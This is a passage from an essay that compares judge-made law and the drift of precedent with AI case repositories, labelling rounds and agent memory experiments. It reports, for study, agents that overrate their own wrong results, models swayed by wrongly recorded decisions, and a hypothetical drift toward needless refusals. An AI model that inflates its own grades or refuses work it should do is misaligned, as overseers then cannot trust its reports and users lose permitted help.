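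Some disagreement can therefore make the law better, because judges who agree have too little reason to improve it. Too much disagreement removes this gain. If the second judge's B is 1, the total error remains at 0.25 and every mistake favours owners. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that judge-made law should do best where it still needs to change but judges aren't deeply divided, and suggest contract and company law as examples. They also predict that rules will be more complicated where judges disagree more, because more judges there will add new conditions.

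These predictions are testable, but the model covers only one small area of law. It also stops after two decisions, because the dispute has only two relevant facts. Once a judge has added crowding, no later judge can change the rule.

### A sensible first decision that does lasting harm

In this model, judge-made law reaches the best possible rule only under very strict conditions. Every judge must be unbiased, earlier cases must be easy to distinguish, and the two kinds of mistake must be equally harmful to society.

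Surprisingly, the last condition is needed even when judges are unbiased. Suppose leashes are such a burden that wrongly making an owner liable does society four times as much harm as wrongly excusing one. A judge who prefers a threshold of 0.8 is then unbiased, since his preferences match the actual harms. The best rule that uses both facts has A at 0.5, D0 at 0.9 and D1 at 0.4, as in the third row of the table.

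But an unbiased first judge, who knows only about aggressiveness, will set A at 0.8, because that is the best single threshold. An unbiased second judge must keep A at 0.8 and can do no better than a D0 of 0.84 and a D1 of 0.16. The total error is then 0.23 instead of 0.17, and the loss to society is 36 per cent higher than necessary.

Each person in this example made the best choice available at the time, without bias or carelessness, but the first choice limited all the later ones, as in Arthur's model where the wrong technique wins. A first judge who thought about the future would fully solve the problem only if he cared as much about the distant future as about the present and also guessed that crowding would come up.

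Overruling solves the problem for these two judges, who agree with each other, because it lets the second judge start again. But Gennaioli and Shleifer found that when judges disagree, overruling usually does not improve the law on average.

### What happens when judges can overrule

*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) uses the same dog example but removes the second fact, so judges can consider only the dog's aggressiveness. A judge who dislikes the current threshold can replace it with his own, at a fixed loss of utility. He does so if the square of the distance between the two thresholds is at least twice that loss.

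Suppose equal numbers of judges prefer thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the cost of overruling is above 0.18, the first judge's rule lasts forever. Between 0.045 and 0.18, judges who prefer 0.2 and 0.8 overrule each other, but they leave a rule of 0.5 in place if the first judge set it. At or below 0.045, every judge replaces any rule he disagrees with, so the law changes whenever the next judge prefers a different threshold.

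If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the average total error is 0.31 in all three situations. Overruling brings no new facts into the law, so it can only replace one judge's preference with another's. Whenever a moderate judge would overrule an extremist, the extremist would also overrule the moderate, so overruling does not tend to improve the rules. Since the average error is the same, Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that people might reasonably prefer a stable rule that lets them plan.

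They found one exception. The law can settle on the efficient rule if unbiased judges find overruling easier than biased judges do, perhaps because colleagues respect them more. With a cost of 0.04 for the judge at 0.5 and 0.1 for the others, the moderate judge overrules both extremes and neither finds it worth overruling him. A few such judges are enough. But this fails if the extremes are too far apart, and in some areas of law the most committed partisans may be the most willing to make the effort to overrule.

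Another version comes closer to drift. Here a large change carries a larger penalty than a small one, so each judge moves the threshold only part of the way toward the one he prefers. If the rule begins at 0.5 and each judge moves it halfway, three judges in a row who prefer 0.8 will take it to 0.65, then 0.725, then about 0.76. Each step is smaller than the one before, and the third would attract little attention. Precedent makes the law fluctuate less than it would if judges went all the way, but it doesn't direct the law toward a better rule. The law never settles, because a run of judges with the opposite preference will move it back.

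Together, the two papers provide an economic argument for distinguishing precedents rather than overruling them, as common-law judges usually prefer to do. The argument is incomplete because neither model lets judges choose between the two methods. It also leaves out candour, although a judge who distinguishes a precedent away may leave people thinking that the old rule still stands.

### The optimists' case for efficient law

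Richard Posner's version of the efficiency hypothesis rests largely on the idea that judges want efficient results. In both models, unbiased judges would help, but a few of them are usually not enough.

Paul Rubin and George Priest offered an argument in 1977 that doesn't depend on what judges want. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, so the people they harm have more reason to go to court rather than settle. Inefficient rules therefore come before judges more often than efficient ones, and even judges who decided at random would replace more of them.

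Gennaioli and Shleifer reply that litigants also consider which judges will hear the case. In their model of lawsuits, the two sides know which party the appeal court favours but disagree about who has the better legal argument. They go to court if the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the damages, exceeds their combined legal costs. If the damages are $10,000 and each side would spend $1,000, they litigate when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. The efficiency of the existing rule does not affect this decision. Someone who would gain from replacing an excellent rule will appeal when a sympathetic court is sitting, and if there are enough dog-bite cases, one of these appeals will eventually succeed.

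In this version, litigation makes the law as unstable as it would be if overruling were no burden to judges. Rubin and Priest expected nearly the opposite.

The reply depends partly on the assumption that damages are the same under good and bad rules, whereas Priest argued that bad rules raise the stakes. Gennaioli and Shleifer answer that biased judges could also raise the stakes by awarding very high or very low damages. They concede that litigants who think about future disputes would challenge inefficient rules more often, which would improve the law somewhat. They still expect efficient rules to fall eventually, when a hostile court gets the chance. The history of the economic loss rule fits that view better than it fits steady improvement, because courts grew stricter about the rule for about twenty years and then more lenient.

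## AI case repositories and a simple model of many labelling rounds

In the dog-bite model, judges influence one another only through the rules they leave behind. Something similar could happen when developers teach an AI system how to behave. Developers need many judgments about which answers are acceptable, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every question a user might ask. Some researchers have therefore proposed a case repository, a stored set of example situations with agreed judgments, to consult when a new situation comes up.

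Judgments like these usually reach an AI system through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the system. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI model compares the answers using a list of written principles. The principles are the anchor text, and the person or AI model that applies them is the labeller.

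### How a case gets into a repository

The idea of a case repository for AI comes from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, a University of Washington project with funding from OpenAI. They began with how a chatbot should respond to requests for legal advice, and collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum about legal problems. One came from the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American players. The company sold players' data and showed them advertisements, and the owner asked what its legal strategy should be.

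The researchers showed such questions to 20 legal experts in six online workshops, along with five ways a chatbot could respond. The chatbot could warn that the question may break its content policy, refuse and recommend a professional, give general advice, give a specific answer that cites particular laws, or ask for more information. The experts said which responses they would accept and what their choice depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether children played, what data it collected, whether the advertisers collected data too, and how it had worded its terms of service.

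GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then used those facts to write new cases. When the researchers told it to vary what the advertisers did, it wrote one version where the advertisers collected no data, one where they kept the data they collected to themselves, and one where they shared it with the company. Paid members of the public rate each of the five responses from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, and for how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also edit cases that make no sense. Feng and colleagues think a case makes a weak precedent if it leaves out key details or if people don't much care how it is decided.

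These entries contain less information than a judge's opinion. A rating records that people thought a response was appropriate, but not which facts persuaded them. In Horty's terms, such an entry is enough for the result model, which uses only the facts and the outcome, but not for the reason model. The experts' lists of relevant facts help, although the experts were not the raters.

### How later decisions use the stored cases

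The University of Washington project page describes reusing stored cases as future work. A program would have to find the stored cases relevant to a new question and turn their ratings into a plan for answering it.

*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something like this for disputes between buyers and sellers on a shopping platform. The platform sends each dispute to 17 volunteer jurors, and the majority decides. Sun and colleagues collected 6,000 of these disputes and tried to reproduce the verdicts with 17 simulated jurors. All 17 run on the same Google model, but each has a different persona. The system turns past verdicts into short guidelines, finds the past case closest in meaning to the new one, and gives each simulated juror the three guidelines that best match its persona.

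When Sun and colleagues added precedents, the share of verdicts that matched those of the real jurors rose from 70.18 to 72.52 per cent. This was the smallest gain from the five improvements they tested, but they added precedents last, when there was less left to gain. Precedents also made the simulated juries slightly worse at reproducing how the 17 votes split.

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the model with cases. OpenAI had already trained models to reason about detailed written safety rules before answering. Jin and colleagues compare such rules to statutes, and add cases that show how the rules apply in particular situations. The model writes out its reasoning about safety, and training reinforces reasoning that leads to good answers. Jin and colleagues report that the trained models are less harmful, resist attacks better and refuse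 fewer harmless requests. Because the cases affect the model through training, it may be hard to tell which case influenced a particular answer.

### Whether new judgments go back into the store

Drift can build up only if labellers use stored cases to make new judgments and then add those judgments to the store. If the store never changes, a mistaken entry can mislead many labellers, but later labellers will stray no further from the anchor text than earlier ones. If labellers add new cases but judge each one directly from the written principles, without seeing earlier judgments, a mistake in one entry doesn't spread to others.

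*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), which first appeared in a Yale law journal in 2025, contains the fullest proposal for such a loop. Members of the public would deliberate about how AI systems should act in particular cases. Developers would then feed the decisions, and the reasons for them, back to the system as "fixed points" that guide its later behavior.

Caputo also suggests that these deliberations should influence which cases a language model writes next. An early decision could then affect which questions come up later, as well as how they are answered. If people began with disputes between landlords and tenants, for example, the repository might fill up with housing cases before the model wrote any about debt.

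| Project | Source of the judgments | Do new judgments join the store? |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Ratings by the public | Planned: new questions would become cases, with input from experts and the public |
| Sun and colleagues | Past verdicts of human juries | The method they describe has no step for adding new verdicts |
| Jin and colleagues | Cases used in training | The feedback they describe is the model's reasoning returning to the model through training |
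| Caputo | Public deliberation | Proposed |

A developer could easily create the loop on the shopping platform by storing the system's verdicts as precedents. Those verdicts matched the real juries' verdicts in 72.92 per cent of the final test cases, so about 27 in every hundred new entries would contradict what a human jury would have decided, and the next simulated jury would use them as guidance.

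It is harder to find out how AI companies handle past judgments under their own published principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compared the legal system with alignment methods, mainly Anthropic's published description of Constitutional AI, and concluded that those methods largely lacked the devices courts use to stay consistent, including stare decisis. Caputo wrote that nobody had yet used the University of Washington approach to train a model. Both statements describe published work, and a company could be keeping a file of difficult cases without saying so.

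### How far the comparison with judges goes

Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment have the same structure. Judges look for patterns in precedents and extend them to new cases, and AI models do the same with training data and new prompts. He compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's theory, because both rely on abstract principles, and he compares case repositories to Sunstein's account of analogy. He discloses that he has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers.

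Caputo's comparison with Dworkin is fairly loose. He matches Dworkin's test of fit to a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, and the test of justification to its later training on principles. But he acknowledges that Dworkin's judge rejects readings of the record that express no principle of justice, whereas a model in its initial training seems to learn whatever patterns are there. A judge can also name a precedent and distinguish or overrule it, which no one can do to a sentence in a model's training data. A repository is a better match for case law because its entries are separate and people can look them up.

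Caputo's comparison with Sunstein again raises the question of who decides which similarities between cases matter. Feng and colleagues had experts decide. Caputo objects that this builds in the experts' own views, and would rather have a language model generate many variations and let the public find the important differences. He also wants public oversight of how AI systems draw analogies, which he compares to Congress passing a law to reverse a court's decision.

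His proposal might reduce the influence of a small group of experts, but it would also remove a fixed list of relevant features, one of the few things that can stop a chain of analogies from drifting. The history of baseball's exemption suggests that a legislature is also a weaker check than it seems.

Each court case also has a loser who may appeal, a safeguard that most repositories would lack. The dockworkers' opponents, the Taco Bell worker and the ballplayer each had a reason to challenge the precedent that hurt their case. A user who gets an unnecessarily cautious answer from a chatbot probably never learns which stored case caused it.

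### How AI labellers read a principle

AI labellers have their own tendencies even without precedents to follow. He et al. reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution as rules and asked five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether the answers in real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

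The researchers also asked each question with no guidance on interpretation, then with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and then with an instruction to read it broadly. When the narrow and broad readings gave opposite results, they checked which result the model had reached without guidance. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but the pattern depended on the rule. Broad readings completely dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most of the models read a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

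This result suggests that models from different developers can lean the same way. It doesn't prove that the models were making mistakes, because a broad reading can be the right one. Each model in this experiment applied the rule afresh every time, so its lean affected each judgment once and could not accumulate.

He and colleagues also found ways to make judgments more consistent. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation often reduced their disagreements, and rewriting a rule could nearly eliminate disagreement among 12 methods of interpretation. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and similar treatment, and the revised version required only that it not promote or condone them. An answer that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. The researchers accept that a rule applied more consistently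 may no longer do what its author wanted. But the rewrite is at least visible, so anyone can compare the two versions and object.

### What a hundred labelling rounds could do

A simple model shows how a small bias could grow once new labels go back into the repository. The model is hypothetical, and its numbers do not come from any of these projects.

Suppose labels run from 0 (a chatbot should answer freely) to 1 (it should refuse). A direct reading of the anchor text gives 0.30 for a certain kind of request, and people label the first case correctly. In each later round, a labeller gets a value from the stored cases, adds 0.005 because it leans slightly towards caution, and stores the result. A difference of 0.005 is too small to notice in a single label. The offset is the gap between a new label and the direct reading.

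If each labeller follows only the latest case, every round adds the full lean of 0.005. After 100 rounds the offset is 100 × 0.005, or 0.50, and the label has moved from 0.30 to 0.80. The chatbot then refuses most requests of a kind that it should usually answer.

If each labeller follows the average of all past cases, the offset grows much more slowly. It is 0.005 after one round. In the next round the labeller averages 0 and 0.005 and adds the lean, which gives 0.0075. After n rounds the offset is

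0.005 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which is about 0.026 after 100 rounds and 0.037 after 1,000. It never stops growing, but it grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds only about 0.0115. Dworkin's judges had a similar experience in the earlier example, where reading the whole record slowed drift without stopping it.

The labeller could also keep going back to the anchor text. Suppose it follows the latest case but gives the text a tenth of the weight:

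new offset = 0.9 × last offset + 0.005

This levels off at 0.005 ÷ 0.1, or 0.05. At that point the text pulls the label back by a tenth of 0.05, or 0.005, in each round, which cancels the lean. The label then stays at about 0.35 however many rounds follow.

| What the labeller follows | Offset after 100 rounds | Offset after 1,000 rounds | Long-run offset | How much of a first-case error of 0.10 remains after 100 rounds |
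|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest case | 0.50 | End of the scale | End of the scale | 0.10 |
| Average of all cases | 0.026 | 0.037 | Keeps growing slowly | 0.10 |
| Latest case, with a tenth of the weight on the text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Almost nothing |
| Average of all cases, with a tenth of the weight on the text | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For a surprisingly long time, averaging does better than occasionally looking at the text. The offset from averaging doesn't reach 0.05 until about 12,400 rounds. A developer with a small repository might reasonably prefer averaging if the lean were the only concern.

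The limit of 0.05 also depends on the text staying the same. The University of Washington researchers suggest that a body of precedents might inform the writing of a constitution. That could improve a vague document, but it could also change the text that limits drift. Suppose the developer rewrites the text every 20 rounds to match the latest label. A labeller who follows the latest case and gives the text a tenth of the weight will then be about 0.22 away from the original text after 100 rounds, instead of 0.05. Anyone who compares the labels with the current text will find almost no gap.

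### Random error and the first case

Real labellers also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose each label, including the first, has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If many developers build repositories from the same text and each follows the average of all past cases in its own repository, the repositories will end up different from one another.

The early errors never wash out. When the tenth label joins the store, it is one of ten, so its error moves the average by a tenth of the error. Later labellers then base their labels on the new average, so adding more cases doesn't dilute the change. The first label's error counts in full, the second's counts by half, the third's by a third, and so on. If the errors are independent, the lasting variance between repositories is the variance of a single error multiplied by

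1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.645

The first case alone contributes 1 ÷ 1.645, or about 61 per cent, of that variance, and the first ten contribute about 94 per cent. With these numbers, the average label in a typical repository ends up about 0.064 above or below the average across all repositories. This is more than twice the offset that the lean produced in 100 rounds, so luck in the first few cases matters more than the lean for a long time.

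Following the latest case makes the repositories differ even more, by about 0.50 after 100 rounds, because every error is carried forward in full. But the first case then accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance. Averaging makes the repositories more alike overall, but the remaining differences depend mostly on how they began.

Averaging slows drift but strengthens path dependence. The trade-off is clearest in comparison with a labeller who follows the latest case but gives the text a tenth of the weight. That labeller's labels vary more, typically by about 0.11, but half of any error is gone after seven rounds. Averaging drifts less than this for roughly the first 12,000 rounds, but a developer who uses it can't undo the effects of the earliest rounds.

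A developer can avoid most of this problem by starting with more than one case. If people independently label 33 cases (the number of questions that Feng and colleagues collected) before anyone consults a precedent, the typical lasting difference falls from 0.064 to about 0.012, because the independent errors partly cancel. This is a strong reason to keep people who judge the early cases from seeing one another's answers.

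The benefit is smaller if a labeller looks up only the most similar cases, as the simulated jurors do. A repository may contain thousands of entries but only one about a particular kind of request. A labeller handling the next such request again follows a single first case.

### When labellers share a lean

The model so far assumes that every labeller leans the same way. If half of them instead lean towards caution by 0.005 and half towards permissiveness by the same amount, and cases are assigned to them at random, a repository that follows the latest case would typically be only about 0.05 from the direct reading after 100 rounds, in either direction, instead of 0.50. With a modest imbalance, such as 60 per cent leaning one way and 40 per cent the other, the average offset is 0.10 after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

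Opposed judges play the same role in the Cardozo theorem, where their biases cancel on average. A developer who uses one AI model for every label has no opposing biases to cancel. Using several models may not help much if, like the five that He and colleagues tested, they are mostly biased in the same direction.

Giving one model several personas may not help much either. Sun and colleagues looked at disputes that the real jurors had decided by 11 votes to 6. Before discussion, the majority of the simulated jurors reached the real verdict only 36.84 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If each of the 17 had been right slightly more often than not and had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right more than half the time, so they were probably making the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues give this figure while discussing disputes that buyers won, so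 the simulated jurors may have shared a bias towards sellers. Discussion raised the rate by 9.21 percentage points, to about 46 per cent.

Caputo sets out the argument that a single AI reviewer would apply a principle more predictably than many people, who have different backgrounds and get tired and distracted. He adds that relying on one reviewer could lose some of the range of meanings that different people find in a principle. The model suggests a further drawback, which is that a single reviewer may reduce random error but puts its own bias into every label. The gain in consistency might well be worth this in a fixed repository, but if new cases are labelled by consulting earlier ones, a small shared bias can eventually do more damage than a lot of random disagreement.

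Human labellers can also lean the same way, especially if a company recruits them in one place and trains them from one manual. A developer could try to balance the AI labellers by telling half of them to read the principles narrowly and half to read them broadly. But the two leans might differ in size, and the difference would still accumulate.

### Starting again from the text

A major advantage of a repository over case law is that its owner can relabel it from scratch. A court has to wait for a suitable case before it can overrule a precedent, and overruling may hurt people who relied on it. A developer can hide all the old labels and have people or AI models judge every stored case again from the anchor text. In the simple model, this brings the offset back to 0.005, the labeller's own lean. If the developer relabelled every 20 rounds, even labellers who followed only the latest case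 would never get much further than 0.10 from the text.

The developer can also build the same repository twice, with the cases in a different order or with different people judging the first few. If the two versions agree on a kind of request, the change probably didn't matter much there, but if they disagree, it may have. Historians can't run this test on the common law, for example by having the courts decide a football case before the baseball cases.

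Relabelling still can't correct a lean that the new labellers share with the old ones. It also works less well if the developer has already used the old labels to train the model that will do the relabelling. Hiding the repository from that model doesn't undo the training, so the old labels may still affect how it reads the text directly. Blackmun had the same difficulty with the word "commerce" in 1972. A model from before that training, or people who have never worked with the repository, would give a more independent reading.

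Expert time also limits relabelling. Feng and colleagues needed six workshops to discuss their questions with 20 experts, and a large repository might contain thousands of cases in medicine, law and mental health. A developer could relabel a random sample and redo the rest only if the sample's labels had changed, but a sample might miss a small group of cases whose labels had drifted far.

People may also rely on stored judgments. On the shopping platform, an honest seller might start filming every parcel because past verdicts had favoured sellers who did. If the platform then relabelled its precedents and stopped giving these films weight, the seller could fairly complain, as the baseball clubs would have if the Supreme Court had overruled their exemption.

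## Experiments on AI systems that reuse their own past decisions

No published experiment seems to have measured how far labels move as people or AI models fill a case repository over many labelling rounds. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a program for simulating societies with language models, describes a scenario in which simulated judges and legal experts would show how case law evolves. Sun and colleagues compare each new case with similar stored ones, but human juries give all the verdicts. Yao, Yang and colleagues ran the closest experiment in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (2026), and they say that researchers still have to study systems that retrieve past cases from a running stream of requests.

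Existing experiments cover separate parts of the loop in which an AI system's past decisions shape its new ones. Some show a model a few past decisions and measure how they change one new decision. Others follow an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, through hundreds of tasks while it keeps notes on earlier ones. The agent experiments cover a long series of tasks, which the first kind do not, but most use tasks with a right answer, such as a database query that either returns the correct figures or doesn't.

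### Refund requests with past decisions attached

Yao and colleagues had a language model approve or deny refunds and similar claims under a written policy, with three past cases in view. They kept each request the same and changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases. They used 65 requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, under paraphrases of nine real policies.

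One customer wanted a refund from Steam, an online game shop, for a game they had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had since removed an online mode that the shop advertised. Steam's policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, but lets the shop consider other requests. The model refused the refund in all six tries when the three past cases carried the decision "deny", and granted it in all six when the same cases carried "approve".

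Across the 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7, even though both models were instructed to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the request. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering weakened the effect but left most of it. On a set of invented policies, the effect fell from 55 points to 37.5.

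The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases deserved approval, the model was less likely to approve the new request, perhaps because the request looked weak next to them. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any past cases, it did so 55.1 per cent of the time.

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported denial |
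|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

When the recorded decisions were right, the two effects partly cancelled out. The model approved 44.1 per cent of requests after seeing rightly approved cases and 28.7 per cent after rightly denied ones, a difference of about 15 points. When the recorded decisions were wrong, the effects reinforced each other and the difference was 68 points, so mistaken decisions swayed the model much more than correct ones. A weak case that had been wrongly approved was an especially persuasive precedent, both because the new request looked good beside it and because the recorded decision was an approval.

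The model might have been using the facts of past cases to notice real weaknesses in the new request. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. Past cases with strong facts lowered the model's approval rate by about 25 percentage points on requests these people would have approved and by about 23 points on requests they would have denied, so the model was not just using the facts to correct its mistakes.

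All these past cases were near-copies of the new request. When the researchers substituted near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points. These more distant precedents hardly changed approval of the requests that DeepSeek always denied on its own. Precedent therefore had the most influence when the request was a close call and the past cases closely matched it, which is also when a developer would most want a repository to help. A growing repository will contain more close matches, so its influence may grow.

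Yao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from wrong entries. Before the model saw a past case, an AI model decided that case again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one. In one test they reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing cases the system was most likely to retrieve. The wrong entries moved new decisions about 40 points in their direction, and re-deciding the past cases cut this shift to between 5 and 10 points.

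The planned measure showed a smaller benefit from the repair because it also counted mistakes that the checking model introduced. When the wrong entries were random, the repair reduced that measure by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, short of the 70 per cent target. A developer who relabels a whole repository from the anchor text would face the same problem of introduced mistakes on a larger scale.

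Discretionary refunds are a fairly good stand-in for value judgments because the policy leaves room for disagreement. But the three human judges settled on an answer for 39 of the 40 requests, and people might not manage that with harder moral questions. The experiment also stops after one step, so it can't show whether one wrong approval would lead to a second, and the second to a third.

### Agents that store everything they do

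In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) let agents add their own results to their store of examples. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on networked devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, looking up the most similar examples for each one.

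The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The figures are success rates over the whole run.

| What the agent added to its store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that an AI model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

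Agents that stored every result did worse than agents that added nothing to the store, and the difference was clear on two of the three tasks. The performance of agents that stored everything stayed flat or fell during the run, while agents that stored only correct results kept improving. This seems to have happened because when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output, whether it was right or wrong. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues also ran a version that stored correct answers in place of the agent's own outputs. They conclude that errors in stored results compound and make later results worse.

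An AI system that follows its records closely therefore passes on more of whatever they contain. Making it follow precedent more closely would help if the repository's entries are good and do harm if they are bad, and a developer may not know which is the case.

The best-performing method in the table can't be used for value judgments because it requires an answer key. Xiong and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for strict checking by people, but people checking a moral label would have only their own judgment to compare it with. An AI model could still approve each entry, but this had mixed results. It nearly doubled the success rate on patient records but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing new.

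### Systems that grade their own results

An agent may have to grade its own work when nobody supplies the right answers. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store these grades and consult them when reusing old results. They found that the agents tended to overrate their wrong results, and argue that a high grade gives a wrong result more influence over later work.

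In one version of their mathematical model, the chance of reusing a result is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its grade and a lower T favours high grades more strongly. Suppose a store holds 80 correct results with a grade of 1 and 20 wrong results. If T is 0.5 and the wrong results are correctly graded 0, they make up about 3 per cent of what the agent reuses. If the agent grades them 0.8 instead, their share rises to about 14 per cent, although the store contains no more mistakes.

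Looking up results by similarity alone removes this effect, but an agent that still sees the grades will trust an overrated result more once it has found it. Judges do something similar when they give extra weight to an opinion because of its author's reputation, as may have happened with Cardozo in New York.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested a correction for inflated memory grades on BIRD, a collection of tasks in which an agent turns ordinary questions into database queries. An agent with no memory answered 52.4 per cent correctly, and one that graded its own memories reached 54.0 per cent. Lowering the grades of suspect memories, without using any right answers, raised this to 56.9 per cent. Inflated grades therefore reduced the benefit of memory in this test but did not eliminate it.

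The paper also proves, within its model, that a checker can't correct the grades if its errors follow the same pattern as the original ones. For the memories studied, using a stronger AI model, a model from another family or a panel of models did not make the checker independent enough. Running a program or looking up a fact can work better because these checks fail for different reasons.

Value judgments can't be tested by running them, as a program can. The most independent check is probably review by people who have never worked with the repository, although they may share a bias with the people who wrote the anchor text.

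### Keeping records and throwing away rules

Agents often summarise past work as general advice before storing it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) asked whether an agent should keep such advice or only the records of what it did. They ran ten rounds with three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it, using tasks from simulated housework, online shopping and school science. In each round, an agent practised on 50 tasks and updated its memory. They then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

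After ten rounds, agents that kept only their inferred advice succeeded on 49.0 per cent of the test tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type. Agents that kept only records succeeded on 53.5 per cent. Agents that kept both succeeded on 49.3 per cent, so adding advice to the records lowered the average success rate.

The best design, which reached 59.9 per cent, kept the records, wrote new advice for each task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the advice. This design also learned when to write advice and what sort to write, which might explain part of its lead. A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent stored the advice afterwards. Llama's success rate in simulated housework was 54.7 per cent when it discarded the advice and 26.7 per cent when it stored it. For Qwen, which performed much better on these tasks, the rates were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent.

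Wang and colleagues suggest that mistaken advice can survive deletion. For example, a shopping agent might wrongly conclude that it should ignore customer reviews, make several purchases without reading any, and store the records. Even if somebody deletes the advice, the agent could later study those purchases and draw the same conclusion. Overruling has a similar weakness, because decisions that relied on the old rule stay in the law reports.

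The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence against storing advice. In most of the six settings the researchers examined, advice was more likely to be suspect if it came from records made while agents were using suspect advice. But the researchers counted advice as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had looked it up, and agents may have looked it up more often for hard tasks. The researchers say this comparison can't show cause and effect.

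The paper's title also slightly overstates its results. Agents with no long-term memory averaged only about 41 per cent, so even the weaker kinds of memory usually helped. One exception was Llama in the science tasks. It scored 9.4 per cent without memory and 7.2 per cent when it kept both records and advice, and its performance had fallen in the later rounds.

For a repository, the results favour storing cases and working out a principle when a new case needs one, rather than passing a summary from round to round. This would have helped the courts that kept repeating Kaufman's rule about delay and harm in arbitration without going back to the statute. But the agents' records showed whether the task succeeded, which moral cases usually don't. A label marking an answer as inappropriate is itself a judgment, so keeping the label, even without a summary, still passes an interpretation on to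 the next round.

### A single error that fades

An error doesn't always grow as a conversation continues. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into conversations with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, and followed its effects over later turns. In each of the 144 conversations they built, they compared what happened when the error entered the model's memory, shaped the user's next question, did both, or did neither.

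The error's effect generally weakened as the conversation went on, but it lasted longer if the error had entered memory. Sometimes the error disappeared from the model's ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about it directly.

Xiao and colleagues' results probably differ from those of Xiong and colleagues because of how many errors enter the store. Xiao and colleagues introduced one false statement and let the conversation continue, whereas an agent that stores everything keeps adding new mistakes. The numerical model of labelling rounds produced the same contrast between a single early error and a small bias in every label.

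Correcting the memory removed 70.2 per cent of the remaining error, while correcting only the user's questions removed 27.5 per cent. Correcting both removed 98.3 per cent. A developer who relabels a repository but keeps the same list of questions may therefore leave some of the old labels' influence in place. This would matter especially under Caputo's proposal, where early decisions affect which cases a model writes next.

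These conversations contained false statements that the researchers could recognise when the statements reappeared. A doubtful moral judgment is harder to trace, because a later labeller can reach the same judgment independently.

### A general lesson from one unlucky result

A repository might also turn an accident into a rule. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested one step of this process in 256 invented work tasks. Each task offered two tools, one that had succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and another that had succeeded 50 to 70 per cent. In one condition, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a new session of the same model read it and chose a tool for the next run.

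The new session also had the full success record and knew about the failure, so the lesson added no information about the tools. Yet across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time with the lesson, compared with 0.4 per cent with an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1 per cent of the time after reading its lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In a lesson for one task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong".

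Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent without it.

The wording of the record seems to matter. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and about 18 points in the half where it left this open. Some of the larger effect may be reasonable, since a recent failure could be a sign that the tool has broken. The two halves also used different tasks, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that a clearer record leaves less room for a misleading lesson.

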